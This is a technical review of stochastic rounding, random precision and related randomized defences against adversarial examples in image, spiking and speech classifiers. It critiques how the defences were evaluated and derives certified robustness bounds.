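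| Centres | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.6 | 59.1 | 40.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 85.8 | 50.6 | 21.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 86.3 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |

Dong and Mao don't mention averaging gradients, so an attack with EOT might be even more effective. With 25 centres, the defence failed almost completely at 8/255. This is compatible with the ImageNet result, because Zhang and Liang had already found that the method needs substantial noise. But it shows how much the robustness depends on coarse rounding, which lowers clean accuracy (89.7% without the defence).

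On handwritten digits, the defence worked with very little randomness. Dong and Mao used about a tenth of the noise that Zhang and Liang had used, and accuracy was still 94.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.24. This fits Chen and colleagues' success with deterministic rounding on the same images.

### Stochastic rounding in spiking networks

Liu and colleagues use plain stochastic rounding as the input stage of a spiking network. A spiking neuron adds its weighted inputs to a running total called the membrane potential. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse, or spike, and the total resets to zero. Otherwise, part of the total leaks away before the next time step. If the threshold is 1 and half the total leaks away each time, a neuron that receives 0.6 at every step reaches 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, and fires on the third step.

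An image doesn't change over time, so the network needs a rule for presenting it at each step. Direct encoding presents the same pixel values every time. Poisson encoding randomly presents each pixel as a 1 or 0, with the pixel's value as the probability of a 1, so a pixel of 0.30 produces an average of 2.4 ones over eight steps.

Stochastic quantization encoding depends on N, the number of steps between 0 and 1. Setting N to 1 gives Poisson encoding, setting it to 255 gives direct encoding for 8-bit images, and values in between give encodings between the two. For CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues chose N = 2, so the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1.

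The table gives accuracy (%) for a VGG-11 network at a budget of 8/255. For the transfer attack, Liu and colleagues made the adversarial examples on a second VGG-11 with direct encoding.

| Encoding | Clean | White-box PGD, 50 steps | Transferred PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 90.85 | 0.00 | 7.38 |
| Stochastic, N = 2 | 87.36 | 6.36 | 62.65 |
| Poisson, N = 1 | 81.67 | 14.66 | 62.89 |

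Coarser rounding increased white-box robustness but lowered clean accuracy. With N = 8, robust accuracy was already close to zero. Going from N = 2 to Poisson encoding raised accuracy under white-box PGD by 8.3 points and lowered it on clean images by 5.7 points.

This trade-off looks worse on larger images. Wu and colleagues tested Poisson encoding on ImageNet with a seven-step PGD attack at the same budget. The encoding lowered one network's clean accuracy from 64.4% to 52.3% and raised its robust accuracy from zero to only 4.7%.

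The transfer results look much better but are weak evidence of robustness against a determined attacker. The second network had no random rounding, so the attacker had prepared for a different defence, as in SHIELD's original test. An attacker who knew about the rounding could train a substitute network that also used it and average over the random draws.

Liu and colleagues also combined the rounding with four training methods. One was adversarial training, and another added a penalty to stop the network from amplifying small changes. The third encouraged sparse gradients, meaning that the loss responds to few of the pixels, and the fourth kept membrane potentials away from the firing threshold. These are the VGG-11 results (%), with 50-step PGD as the attack:

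| Training | Direct, clean | Direct, PGD | Stochastic, clean | Stochastic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.85 | 0.00 | 87.36 | 6.36 |
| Adversarial | 89.81 | 14.06 | 88.51 | 20.80 |
| Adversarial with penalty | 90.44 | 13.15 | 87.42 | 24.05 |
| Sparse gradients | 89.28 | 8.08 | 86.10 | 21.98 |
| Threshold distance | 90.25 | 0.01 | 85.69 | 9.84 |

Stochastic rounding added between 6 and 14 points in every row. But these networks had low accuracy without it, because adversarial training used a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the test budget. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which doesn't use spikes or random rounding, had 46% accuracy at 8/255. The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With N = 3, rounding raised the accuracy of adversarial training under 50-step PGD only from 8.30% to 9.18%, and it lowered clean accuracy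 by 2.4 points.

### What the attack on the spiking networks left out

A spike, like rounding, is a sudden jump, so both training and attacks replace its gradient with a smooth substitute called a surrogate gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attackers often reuse the surrogate from training, which can make the attack ineffective and the network look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues avoided this by trying several surrogates and two ways of computing the gradient, and reporting the strongest attack.

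Their attack deals less thoroughly with the random rounding, and they report no EOT attack. The straight-through estimator adds up a pixel's gradients over all eight time steps, so a single run includes eight draws of the rounding and some of the noise cancels. But the eight draws together determine which neurons fire, so another run with different draws can give a different gradient.

One result suggests that this noise disturbed the attacks. Liu and colleagues also used adaptive PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size to the attack's progress and is usually stronger than plain PGD. On the ordinarily trained VGG-11 with stochastic rounding, accuracy was 16.82% after ten steps of APGD and 9.43% after ten steps of plain PGD. APGD was the weaker attack for all 15 combinations of network, dataset and training method that used stochastic rounding, by 5.7 to 14.7 percentage points.

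Noise could plausibly cause this. APGD keeps track of the highest loss so far and returns to that point when progress stalls. If the loss at a point varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 between random draws, the highest of ten readings will be about 0.46 above the true average, even if the attack has made no progress. APGD may then return to a point where the loss was high only because of the random draw, or shorten its steps unnecessarily. Common implementations also save images that the network misclassified during the attack, and some of those mistakes won't recur with new draws. Plain PGD records neither the highest loss nor the misclassified images.

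The number of steps is another possible explanation. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, gave APGD 100 steps, and ten may be too few for it to adjust. Liu and colleagues' transfer results offer some support for this. Transferred examples from ten-step APGD left 18.84% accuracy, while those from a one-step attack left only 8.23%, and rounding noise can't have caused that difference because neither VGG-11 used random rounding.

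Even so, ten steps were usually enough for APGD in white-box attacks on networks with direct encoding. Among those 15 combinations, APGD was stronger than ten-step PGD in ten, equal in two and weaker in three. In two of those three, the difference was below 0.1 points. In the third, accuracy was 10.00% under APGD and zero under PGD. As CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, APGD may have failed on one of them, perhaps because of a numerical problem. Noise from the rounding is therefore the most likely main cause of APGD's poor results on the random networks, though a shortage of steps may have contributed.

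Plain PGD also uses noisy gradients, so the 6.36% figure is probably too high as well. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 30 reduced accuracy from 9.43% to 6.75%, but further steps made little difference. The attack may still not have found the worst perturbation, because noisy gradients can keep pushing pixels back and forth even when it takes more steps of the same size.

EOT has strengthened attacks on similar networks. Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the input of a spiking network for CIFAR-10, and averaging the gradients lowered its robust accuracy from 37.28% to 28.72%. With more noise, averaging lowered it from 58.94% to 48.93%. They took the remaining accuracy as evidence that the defence works, but their plain PGD attack had only seven steps, so a longer attack with more noise draws might lower it further.

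For Poisson encoding, *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) describes an attack that averages two draws per step and replaces the gradient of the encoding with the gradient at the network's first layer. The same attack would work against stochastic rounding with any N, and averaging more draws would strengthen it. If EOT affected Liu and colleagues' ordinarily trained VGG-11 as much as it affected Wu and colleagues' networks, little or nothing would remain of the VGG-11's 6.36%.

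## What happens when weights or activations are randomly rounded?

Randomly rounding weights or activations makes each forward pass use a slightly different classifier. Researchers have tried this with random binary weights, random rounding of a network's internal features, chaotic noise, and a randomly chosen number of bits.

### Random binary weights

Galloway and colleagues stored each weight w as an ordinary number but ran their networks with binary weights, −1 or 1. In the random versions, the third layer redraws its weights on every forward pass. Each weight becomes 1 with probability

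p = (w + 1)/2

clipped to the range 0 to 1, and −1 otherwise. This is stochastic rounding with a step of 2. A stored weight of 0.4 becomes 1 in 70% of draws, so its average is 0.4 and its variance is 1 − w², or 0.84.

The values entering the layer are also −1 or 1, so each weight adds the same amount of noise whatever the image. An attacker therefore can't remove the noise by moving pixels onto quantization levels, as they can when the input is randomly rounded. But random weights don't block the gradient, because the drawn weights are constant within a forward pass. The attacker needs a substitute gradient only for the binary activations.

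Galloway and colleagues tested the networks on handwritten digits, using the Carlini–Wagner attack to try to make them misclassify each image as each of the nine other digits. The table gives accuracy (%) after 100 iterations. The number of kernels (filters) in the first layer indicates the network's size.

| Network | 64 kernels | 128 kernels | 256 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed binary weights | 7 | 12 | 22 |
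| Random binary weights in one layer | 71 | 57 | 46 |

The best full-precision network kept 1.8% accuracy. After 1,000 iterations, the 64-kernel random network still had 38% accuracy, compared with 19% for fixed binary networks and 0% for full-precision networks.

Galloway and colleagues attribute this to the changing gradients, and describe an attack of n steps as an attack on an ensemble of n networks. But attacking many random draws of the network also lets an attacker average out the noise, and using ten times as many iterations cut the random network's accuracy almost in half.

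The 38% can't measure robustness, because the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. It could replace a 3 with a clean picture of an 8, which the 64-kernel random network would classify as an 8 about 92% of the time. A search that worked properly would therefore leave very little accuracy. The 19% for fixed binary networks can't measure robustness either, and gradient masking is its likely cause.

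The attack may also have kept changes that succeeded only by chance. Standard versions keep the smallest change that has succeeded so far, which on a random network may fail on the next draw. Consistent with this, the average change was smaller for the 64-kernel random network (a Euclidean length of 1.9) than for the fixed one (3.1).

Larger random networks were less robust, although larger fixed networks were more robust. One would expect this if the random networks' protection came from noise. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs and stored weights of 0.4 or −0.4. The typical noise in its total is √(1,000 × 0.84), or about 29, and an attacker who flips 100 inputs in the harmful direction shifts the total by 80. With 4,000 inputs and 400 flips, the noise doubles to 58 but the shift quadruples to 320. The network's error on clean images also fell with size, from 8% to 3%.

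None of these attacks averaged gradients over several random draws at each step. In the transfer attack described earlier, random rounding lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained binary networks from about 95% to between 56% and 78%. Undefended full-precision networks kept 73–79% accuracy under the same attack, so only the largest randomly rounded network matched them.

### Rounding the image and the features

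Farkya and colleagues designed a quantizer that can move a value past its two nearest levels. It works as follows:

1. Take every pair of levels with one below the value and one above it, and work out the ordinary stochastic rounding odds for that pair.
2. Weight each pair by (1 − d₁/α)(1 − d₂/α), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the value to the two levels, measured in quantization steps. Ignore levels further away than α.
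3. Add up the weighted odds for each level and rescale them to sum to 1.

Suppose the levels are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, the value is 5.3 and α is 2. The value then becomes 4 with probability 11%, 5 with 52%, 6 with 33% and 7 with 4%. The variance is 0.53, compared with 0.21 for ordinary stochastic rounding.

The average is still 5.3. Farkya and colleagues report that the bias was low in practice, but the formula has none, because every pair preserves the average and so does any mixture of pairs. The attacker's perturbation therefore survives on average here too.

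The CIFAR-10 experiments used 16 levels and α = 16, so a mid-grey pixel can be rounded to any level. If the levels run from black to white, the noise at that pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.24. Ordinary stochastic rounding would need a grid as coarse as three levels to produce that much noise.

The quantizer acts on the image and again on the features, the list of numbers that the final part of the network uses to choose a class. The defence runs 16 times with fresh draws in both places and combines the results. Training minimizes

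classification loss + β · I(X; T) + μ · (spacing of the feature levels)

where X is the rounded image and T is a rounded feature. The last term is there because the feature levels stretch from the smallest feature value to the largest. A network that amplifies its features would also amplify the rounding noise.

The middle term is the mutual information, which measures how much a feature reveals about which rounding of the image the network received:

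I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. Suppose an image has two equally likely roundings, and a feature is high 90% of the time for one and 10% of the time for the other. Then H(T) is 1 bit, H(T | X) is 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is their difference, 0.53 bits. If the feature is high half the time for both roundings, the mutual information is zero.

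Farkya and colleagues intended this term to raise H(T | X) and so make the 16 runs differ from each other. But a feature that is high 90% of the time for both roundings also has zero mutual information, so the term can equally reward features that hardly vary. They found that networks with higher H(T | X) resisted attacks better, but those networks also had noisier rounding.

These are their CIFAR-10 results (%), with the perturbation budget on a scale from 0 to 1:

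| Network | Attacker's draws | Clean | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.02 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1 | 91.73 | 22.57 | 7.81 | 11.99 | 5.54 |
| Random rounding of the image only | 16 | 86.72 | 51.35 | 48.96 | 12.10 | 18.81 |
| Full method | 16 | 85.93 | 55.79 | 53.13 | 20.12 | 24.79 |
| Full method | 1 | 78.80 | 69.93 | 70.10 | 35.36 | 54.10 |

The full method kept 53.13% accuracy under PGD at a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), without adversarial training. Rounding the image accounts for most of that accuracy, and the second quantizer and the new training terms add about four points.

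Farkya and colleagues have a reasonable case that the test was fair. Their attacker knew the whole defence, could send gradients through the quantizer, and used EOT with 16 draws, as many as the network used in training. They treat the 70.10% for a single draw as a best case that nobody should rely on. They also argue that the attack takes a lot of computation, because it runs at full precision while the defence needs only 4-bit activations.

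But their own table suggests that the attack was weak. At a budget of 0.1, the one-step attack left 20.12% accuracy and PGD left 24.79%, although PGD had between 10 and 40 steps. At 0.02, PGD beat the one-step attack by only 2.7 points on the defended network, compared with 14.8 points on the undefended one. Even the undefended network kept 5.54% under PGD at 0.1, whereas Liu and colleagues' undefended network fell to zero after ten steps at less than a third of that budget. (The text of the paper gives the larger budget as 10/255, but 0.1 is about 25/255.)

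Sixteen draws may also be too few. Accuracy fell from 70.10% to 53.13% as the attacker went from one draw to 16, and Farkya and colleagues observed a steady decline as they added draws. However, the defender probably used fewer draws in the last row, which may explain part of the difference between the last two rows. Clean accuracy is seven points lower in the last row, and the attacker can't affect clean accuracy.

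A smaller network for handwritten digits showed the opposite pattern. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 27.94% with one draw and 38.33% with 16. Averaging should make an attack stronger, so either the extra draws helped the defender more or something was wrong with the gradients.

The way the attack handled the quantizer could be responsible. It used Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the random choice of one level with a random weighted average of the levels. A temperature controls how close this average comes to a single level, and the attack kept the temperature used in training. A temperature that works well for training may not give an attacker useful gradients. The attacker could try other temperatures or the straight-through estimator.

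Random rounding showed no clear advantage over Defensive Quantization, a deterministic method from Lin and colleagues, in the only direct comparison of the two. Under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 50.1% with random rounding and 49.8% with 4-bit Defensive Quantization. On clean inputs, it was 89.4% with random rounding and 95.8% with Defensive Quantization.

### Chaotic noise

Osama, Gadallah and colleagues (2024), in *Chaotic neural network quantization and its robustness against adversarial attacks*, rounded a network's parameters with noise from chaotic systems, which follow fixed equations but produce output that looks random. One of these, the Hénon map, repeatedly updates two numbers. With its usual constants, the rule is

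xₙ₊₁ = 1 − 1.4xₙ² + yₙ and yₙ₊₁ = 0.3xₙ

Starting from zero, x becomes 1, −0.4, 1.076, −0.741 and so on. A tiny change in the starting point soon leads to a completely different sequence.

Clean accuracy was comparable to that of deterministic quantization, and accuracy under attack was up to 43% higher. Noise from two chaotic systems, the Hénon map and the Lorenz system, also gave better protection than uniform or Gaussian noise.

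The 43% gain is the largest across several attack scenarios, and it is measured against deterministic quantization, which Osama and colleagues say severely reduces accuracy and robustness. A full-precision network with adversarial training would be a stronger baseline.

Chaos itself shouldn't stop a white-box attacker. Anyone who knows the equations can generate sequences from many starting points and average the gradients, just as with ordinary noise. An attacker who also knows the starting point can reproduce the noise exactly. The advantage over Gaussian noise may simply come from the mean, since the values of x from the Hénon map average about 0.26 instead of zero. Unless the designer corrects for this, the noise shifts the weights as well as scattering them. A fair comparison would give every type of noise the same mean and variance.

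### Randomness in training and randomness at test time

Randomly rounding the weights produces a random network only if the defender redraws them at test time. Otherwise the network is fixed, so EOT has no randomness to average over, and the right test is an ordinary attack with a suitable substitute for the rounding.

Most uses of stochastic rounding in deep learning are in training. *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024) uses it to keep weights at low precision throughout training. According to *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), NVIDIA's 4-bit training method uses it for gradients, but whether it helps accuracy on ordinary inputs at inference is an open question. A defender who wants random rounding at test time is also limited by hardware, which supports it only for particular formats and operations.

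Training noise could still produce a more robust network. *Faults That Fortify* describes networks trained on a graphics card running at 0.81 to 0.84 volts instead of the usual 1.03, which causes small random arithmetic errors. Under 100-step PGD, these networks were more accurate than ones trained at normal voltage at every perturbation budget where either kept any accuracy. The advantage also held with adversarial training, but was smaller for the largest network.

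Random gradients can't explain this result, because the finished networks are deterministic. But it is hard to see why the errors would help, because nearly all of them affected the fractional digits of a number, and running a trained network at the lower voltage barely changed its accuracy. Tiny numerical differences can make two training runs produce quite different networks, so the comparison needs many repeated runs to rule out chance.

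A quantized network can also be made random without random rounding. In *Stochastic-Shield* (2021), Qendro, Ha and colleagues filtered the inputs to ordinary 8-bit networks, left dropout on at test time and averaged the results of five passes. This raised one network's accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack from 69.7% to 83.6%. But 69.7% is very high for an undefended network under that attack, so the test provides little evidence about the defence. Qendro and colleagues acknowledge that the attack wasn't very strong.

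### Choosing the precision at random

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) chooses the number of bits at random but rounds deterministically. The idea came from the observation that adversarial examples made against an adversarially trained network at one precision often failed at another.

*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents a chip designed for networks that switch precision in this way. For each input, the network picks a precision from 4 to 16 bits and rounds all its weights and activations to it. In a common rounding scheme for numbers between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.4 becomes 0.429 at 4 bits, 0.400 at 5, 0.387 at 6 and 0.402 at 8.

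Training also uses a random precision at each step, both to create the adversarial examples and to update the weights. Each precision has its own normalization layers, which rescale the activations. Fu and colleagues chose this to make attacks transfer less well between precisions.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and assumed that the attacker also picks a precision at random. Under 20-step PGD, random precision raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 51.17% to 65.15%, with almost no change on clean images. For a larger network, WideResNet-32, accuracy under attack rose from 54.61% to 66.75%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.25% to 81.52%.

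The set has only 13 precisions, so an attacker can average over all of them at every step instead of sampling them. Fu and colleagues tried this attack on the ResNet-18, which kept 60.14% accuracy. They took the remaining nine-point gain as evidence that the defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

But AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks not designed for this defence, reduced the same network's accuracy to 54.56%. The attack that averaged over every precision had therefore missed many adversarial examples.

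Fu and colleagues also say that the defence shows none of the usual signs of gradient masking, partly because it held up against Bandits, an attack that only queries the model. But their Bandits results suggest otherwise, because a larger perturbation budget should help an attack that is working properly. When the budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy fell from 59.75% to 46.04% without random precision, but only from 71.75% to 70.52% with it.

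### A retest with a longer attack

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, found a more basic problem, which is that the original attack on Double-Win Quant stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. This makes no difference for a deterministic network, because the image stays misclassified. With random precision, the attack can stop because the network misclassifies the image at one precision, even if the other 12 still give the right answer. The final test then draws a new precision, which may be one of those 12.

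Dong and colleagues ran all the steps on every image instead. The table compares the results (%). In the first column are the results Fu and colleagues got for full-precision networks with the same kind of adversarial training.

| Network and attack | Full precision | Random precision, Fu and colleagues | Random precision, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 51.17 | 65.15 | 52.18 |
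| ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 47.18 | 54.56 | 49.70 |
| WideResNet-32, PGD | 54.61 | 66.75 | 53.96 |
| WideResNet-32, AutoAttack | 51.66 | 58.54 | 53.30 |

The gain under PGD almost disappears for the smaller network and becomes a slight loss for the larger one. Under AutoAttack, a gain of about two points remains. The PGD results differ because the stopping rule changed. Dong and colleagues got 65.77% and 66.75% when they let the attack stop early. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18's gain under PGD shrank from 13.8 points to 2.0.

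Dong and colleagues had a reason to look for weaknesses, because they were promoting a rival defence that chooses normalization layers at random. But they used the original code and, for the larger network, the original trained weights. Their attack may even have been too weak. Their own ResNet-18 kept 59.79% accuracy under PGD but 66.35% under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger attack. This suggests that randomness was still disrupting the attacks, and they don't mention averaging over precisions. A stronger attack could therefore remove the remaining two points too.

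### When there are only a few networks to choose from

Averaging isn't always the best attack when a defence switches between a few networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied defences that pick one network at random for each input. Suppose there are two networks, chosen equally often, and an attacker changes two pixels by a and b. The true class leads its rival by

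1 − 20a − 20b in the first network and 1 + 20a − 20b in the second

Raising both pixels by the full budget of 8/255 reduces the first network's lead to −0.25 and leaves the second network's lead unchanged, so the attack succeeds half the time. But when an attack on the average loss starts from the clean image, the effects of a cancel out, so the attack changes only b. Both networks then have a lead of 0.37, and the attack always fails.

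A random starting point would break the tie in this example. But Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples even when every network is linear. For each network in turn, their own attack computes a change to the input that would fool that network, combines it with the changes so far, and keeps the result unless overall accuracy rises.

A defence that chooses between two adversarially trained networks had seemed about 15 points more robust than a single adversarially trained network under PGD on the average loss. Under a new attack that considers each network separately, it was less robust than the single network. Random precision is the same kind of defence with 13 networks instead of two, so this attack would be a natural next test. The attack could not be used in the same way on random rounding of individual weights or pixels, which produces far too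 many networks or images to consider separately.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that stronger attacks had already broken EMPIR, an earlier ensemble of networks at different precisions.

Double-Win Quant also depends on attacks transferring poorly between precisions, which isn't always the case. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageNet networks that had no adversarial training, using a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Examples made on a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled the 4-bit version 88.4% of the time and the 2-bit version 85.4%. When the attacker had only a different network, a ResNet-34, examples made on its 2-bit version transferred better than those made on its full-precision version, whatever the target's precision.

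To improve transfer further, Yang and colleagues trained one substitute network to run at several precisions and used all of those precisions to create each example. An attacker could use the same approach against a defence that chooses its precision at random, without access to the defender's network.

Double-Win Quant is also weak against visible patches, according to *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, which rates it as strong against small changes to pixels. Dong and colleagues' retest suggests that the rating for small changes is too generous.

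*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) applies random precision to speech recognition. The systems switch between the standard 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, without retraining. Performance on unattacked audio hardly changed for most systems, although one system's word error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

The 16-bit formats can stop an attack even though the errors they introduce are typically well below 1% of a number's value. This is probably because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. It tends to stop just past the point where the transcription changes, so a small numerical error can reverse the effect. An attacker could get round this by making the change slightly larger or by optimizing it for all three formats at once.

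Pizarro and colleagues tried the second option as an adaptive attack, which takes only about three times as much computation per step. They also detected attacks by flagging any recording whose transcriptions in the three formats disagreed too much. They report that combining this check with an existing detector forces the adaptive attacker to add clearly audible noise. An attack that changes all three transcriptions in the same way would pass the check, so the existing detector probably provides much of that protection.

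## What robustness can be proved?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit can alter the network's answer for a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. For stochastic rounding of the input, a basic certificate takes only a few lines to derive, but it covers far smaller changes than the usual limit of 8/255.

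### A guarantee for rounded pixels

Stochastic rounding turns a pixel value x into

Δ · ⌊x/Δ + u⌋

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With Δ = 0.5, a pixel of 0.30 gives x/Δ = 0.6. It therefore rounds up to 0.5 if u is at least 0.4, which happens 60% of the time.

Suppose an attacker raises the pixel to 0.33, and the original and changed pixels use the same u. The changed pixel rounds up if u is at least 0.34. The two pixels round differently only if u lies between 0.34 and 0.40, which happens 6% of the time. In general, the chance is the size of the change divided by Δ.

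Sharing u is only a device for the proof. A real defender draws new random numbers each time, which doesn't change the average output for each image.

For a whole image, let S be the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. The chance that at least one value rounds differently is at most S/Δ. Otherwise the network receives exactly the same input, so the average probability of any class can change by at most S/Δ. In the worst case, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains as much. The expected classifier (the average over all random draws) therefore keeps its answer as long as

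S < Δ · (p₁ − p₂)/2

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the top two classes.

This guarantee is weak. With Δ = 0.5 and a network that predicts with 100% confidence on every draw, S must stay below 0.25. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers only about 0.02/255 per value, almost 400 times less than the usual budget of 8/255. If the attacker changes values by the full 8/255, the certificate covers changes to only seven of them.

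The guarantee is weak partly because it holds for any network, including one designed to react to a single misplaced pixel. A real network may be much more robust than the guarantee shows.

Using several independent draws within one prediction makes the guarantee even weaker. If the network receives T separately rounded copies of the image, any of them might differ, so the limit on S shrinks by a factor of T. Liu and colleagues' spiking network rounds each image afresh at eight time steps. With Δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.03125, slightly less than 8/255, so the certificate doesn't cover a full-budget change to even one value. The extra draws make both the original pixel and the attacker's change easier to recover. Averaging the final outputs of separate runs doesn't weaken the guarantee this way, because each run uses only one draw.

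The proof also works for rounded activations, but S is then the summed change in the activations, which earlier layers may have amplified. The proof gives no guarantee for randomly rounded weights, because the network still receives two different inputs on every draw, even if the clean and attacked images pass through the same weights.

### Published certificates for summed changes

Levine and Feizi give the most developed version of this argument. They place random thresholds a fixed distance apart and replace each pixel value with the midpoint between the thresholds on either side of it. Their bound is the one above, with the distance between thresholds in place of Δ. Away from the ends of the pixel range, rounding their midpoint to the nearest level gives stochastic rounding, which therefore passes less information to the network for the same guarantee.

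The proof adds up the chances for individual pixels, so it doesn't require the pixels' random numbers to be independent. Levine and Feizi use this to remove the randomness. They give every pixel a fixed offset and add one shared random number to all the offsets. An 8-bit image has only 256 possible pixel values, so the shared number has a limited set of distinct effects, and the defender can compute the exact average by running the network once for each. This takes 128 runs with a spacing of 128/255, whereas independent rounding would involve up to 2³⁰⁷² combinations.

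Adding uniform noise to the pixels gives the same guarantee, but only if the noise is independent across pixels. Suppose two pixels are 0.8 and 0.2, and a classifier checks whether they differ by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both leaves the difference at 0.6. An attacker who changes them to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces it to 0.2, which changes the answer for every draw of the noise.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's best certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at four limits on the summed change, alongside their results for independent uniform noise.

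| Summed change | Same change spread over all values | Random thresholds | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04/255 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0.08/255 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 0.17/255 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 0.33/255 | 36.5 | 27.1 |

These guarantees are useful against an attacker who changes a few pixels, but not against one who changes them all. They also require very coarse rounding. In the last row, the thresholds are about 12 apart, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. In any one run, about 92% of the values have no threshold in that range, and the method replaces them all with the same mid-grey. The network's accuracy on clean images is 55%.

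### The certificate for randomized discretization

Zhang and Liang prove a different guarantee for randomized discretization, their defence that adds Gaussian noise to an image and then rounds each pixel to one of a few colours. It limits the change to each pixel value instead of the sum. The proof has four steps:

1. Bound the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the randomized versions of the clean image and any attacked image. With Gaussian noise alone, this is at most nε²/(2σ²) for n pixel values. With rounding, it is at most the sum of the worst divergence at each pixel, plus a term for the choice of colours.
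2. Apply the data-processing inequality, which says that no further processing can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The divergence between the network's answers is therefore no larger than the one between its inputs.
3. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which says that the probability of any outcome can differ by at most √(KL/2) between the two distributions.
4. Compare this with the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. An attack can lower the margin by at most twice the limit in step 3, or √(2 · KL).

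The correct answer therefore stays the most likely one if

KL < margin²/2

Zhang and Liang's Proposition 2 has this inequality reversed, but the text leading up to it is correct, and Dong and Mao restate the result with the inequality in the right direction. If the condition holds, a majority vote over enough draws gives the correct answer with high probability.

The largest possible margin is 1, so the total divergence must stay below 0.5. Consider handwritten digits with a budget of 0.1, noise of 0.15, and levels at 0 and 1. A black pixel contributes about 0.0025, because it nearly always rounds to black with or without the attack. But 784 black pixels contribute 1.9, which exceeds the limit. Zhang and Liang therefore also tested a version that first shrinks the image, to 7 by 7 pixels at this budget. Forty-nine black pixels contribute 0.12. Pixels near the midpoint contribute much more,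 about 0.14 each, so four of them would exceed the limit.

With shrinking, certified accuracy on the digits was higher at every budget than the undefended network's measured accuracy, which was 12.0% at a budget of 0.1. Removing shrinking lowered certified accuracy but raised measured accuracy, so the proof understates the defence. These certificates seem to depend on choosing the levels in advance. With the 100 sampled pixels that Zhang and Liang list for choosing colours, the extra term in step 1 would be about 22 at a budget of 0.1.

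Zhang and Liang compare the defence's 94.4% accuracy at this budget with figures of 84% to 93.8% for earlier networks with certificates. But the 94.4% was measured under only one attack, not proved. They also cite a deterministic method with a certified accuracy of 97.7%, although it requires retraining the network.

On ImageNet, the certificates covered only changes below 0.1/255, although the defence kept 29.4% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 4/255. The certificates are this small mostly because the images have so many pixels. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and with noise of 32/255, the Gaussian bound reaches 0.5 at a budget of about 0.06/255. Rounding reduced the divergence to about a third of its value, which raises the limit to only 0.11/255.

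The same four steps can improve the guarantee for plain stochastic rounding if the pixels round independently. In the best case, every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image is halfway between two levels. With Δ = 0.5, the certificate for such an image covers changes of up to about 1.15/255 to every value, compared with 0.02/255 from the simpler proof. But if every pixel is exactly on a level, the certificate covers only 0.02/255, because there is no noise to hide the attacker's change.

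### Rounding patches instead of pixels

Dong and Mao extended randomized discretization from single pixels to small patches, a technique called vector quantization. Their defence adds noise to the patches, groups them into clusters, and replaces each patch with the centre of a nearby cluster. One version cuts the image into separate patches. The other uses overlapping patches and combines their values at each pixel, giving more weight to patches that changed less. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, with an adversarially trained network for comparison.

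| Defence | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 2-by-2 patches, 10 centres | 62.8 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 45.3 |
| Overlapping 4-by-4 patches, 25 centres | 77.6 | 71.2 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Adversarial training (MART) | 83.1 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 32.2 |

Accuracy with overlapping patches falls by only six points when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, which suggests that the attack wasn't working properly. The paper doesn't describe a smooth substitute for the clustering or for the choice of centre, and an attack without one would have poor gradients. The patches' lead of almost 30 points over adversarial training at the largest budget may therefore overstate their robustness.

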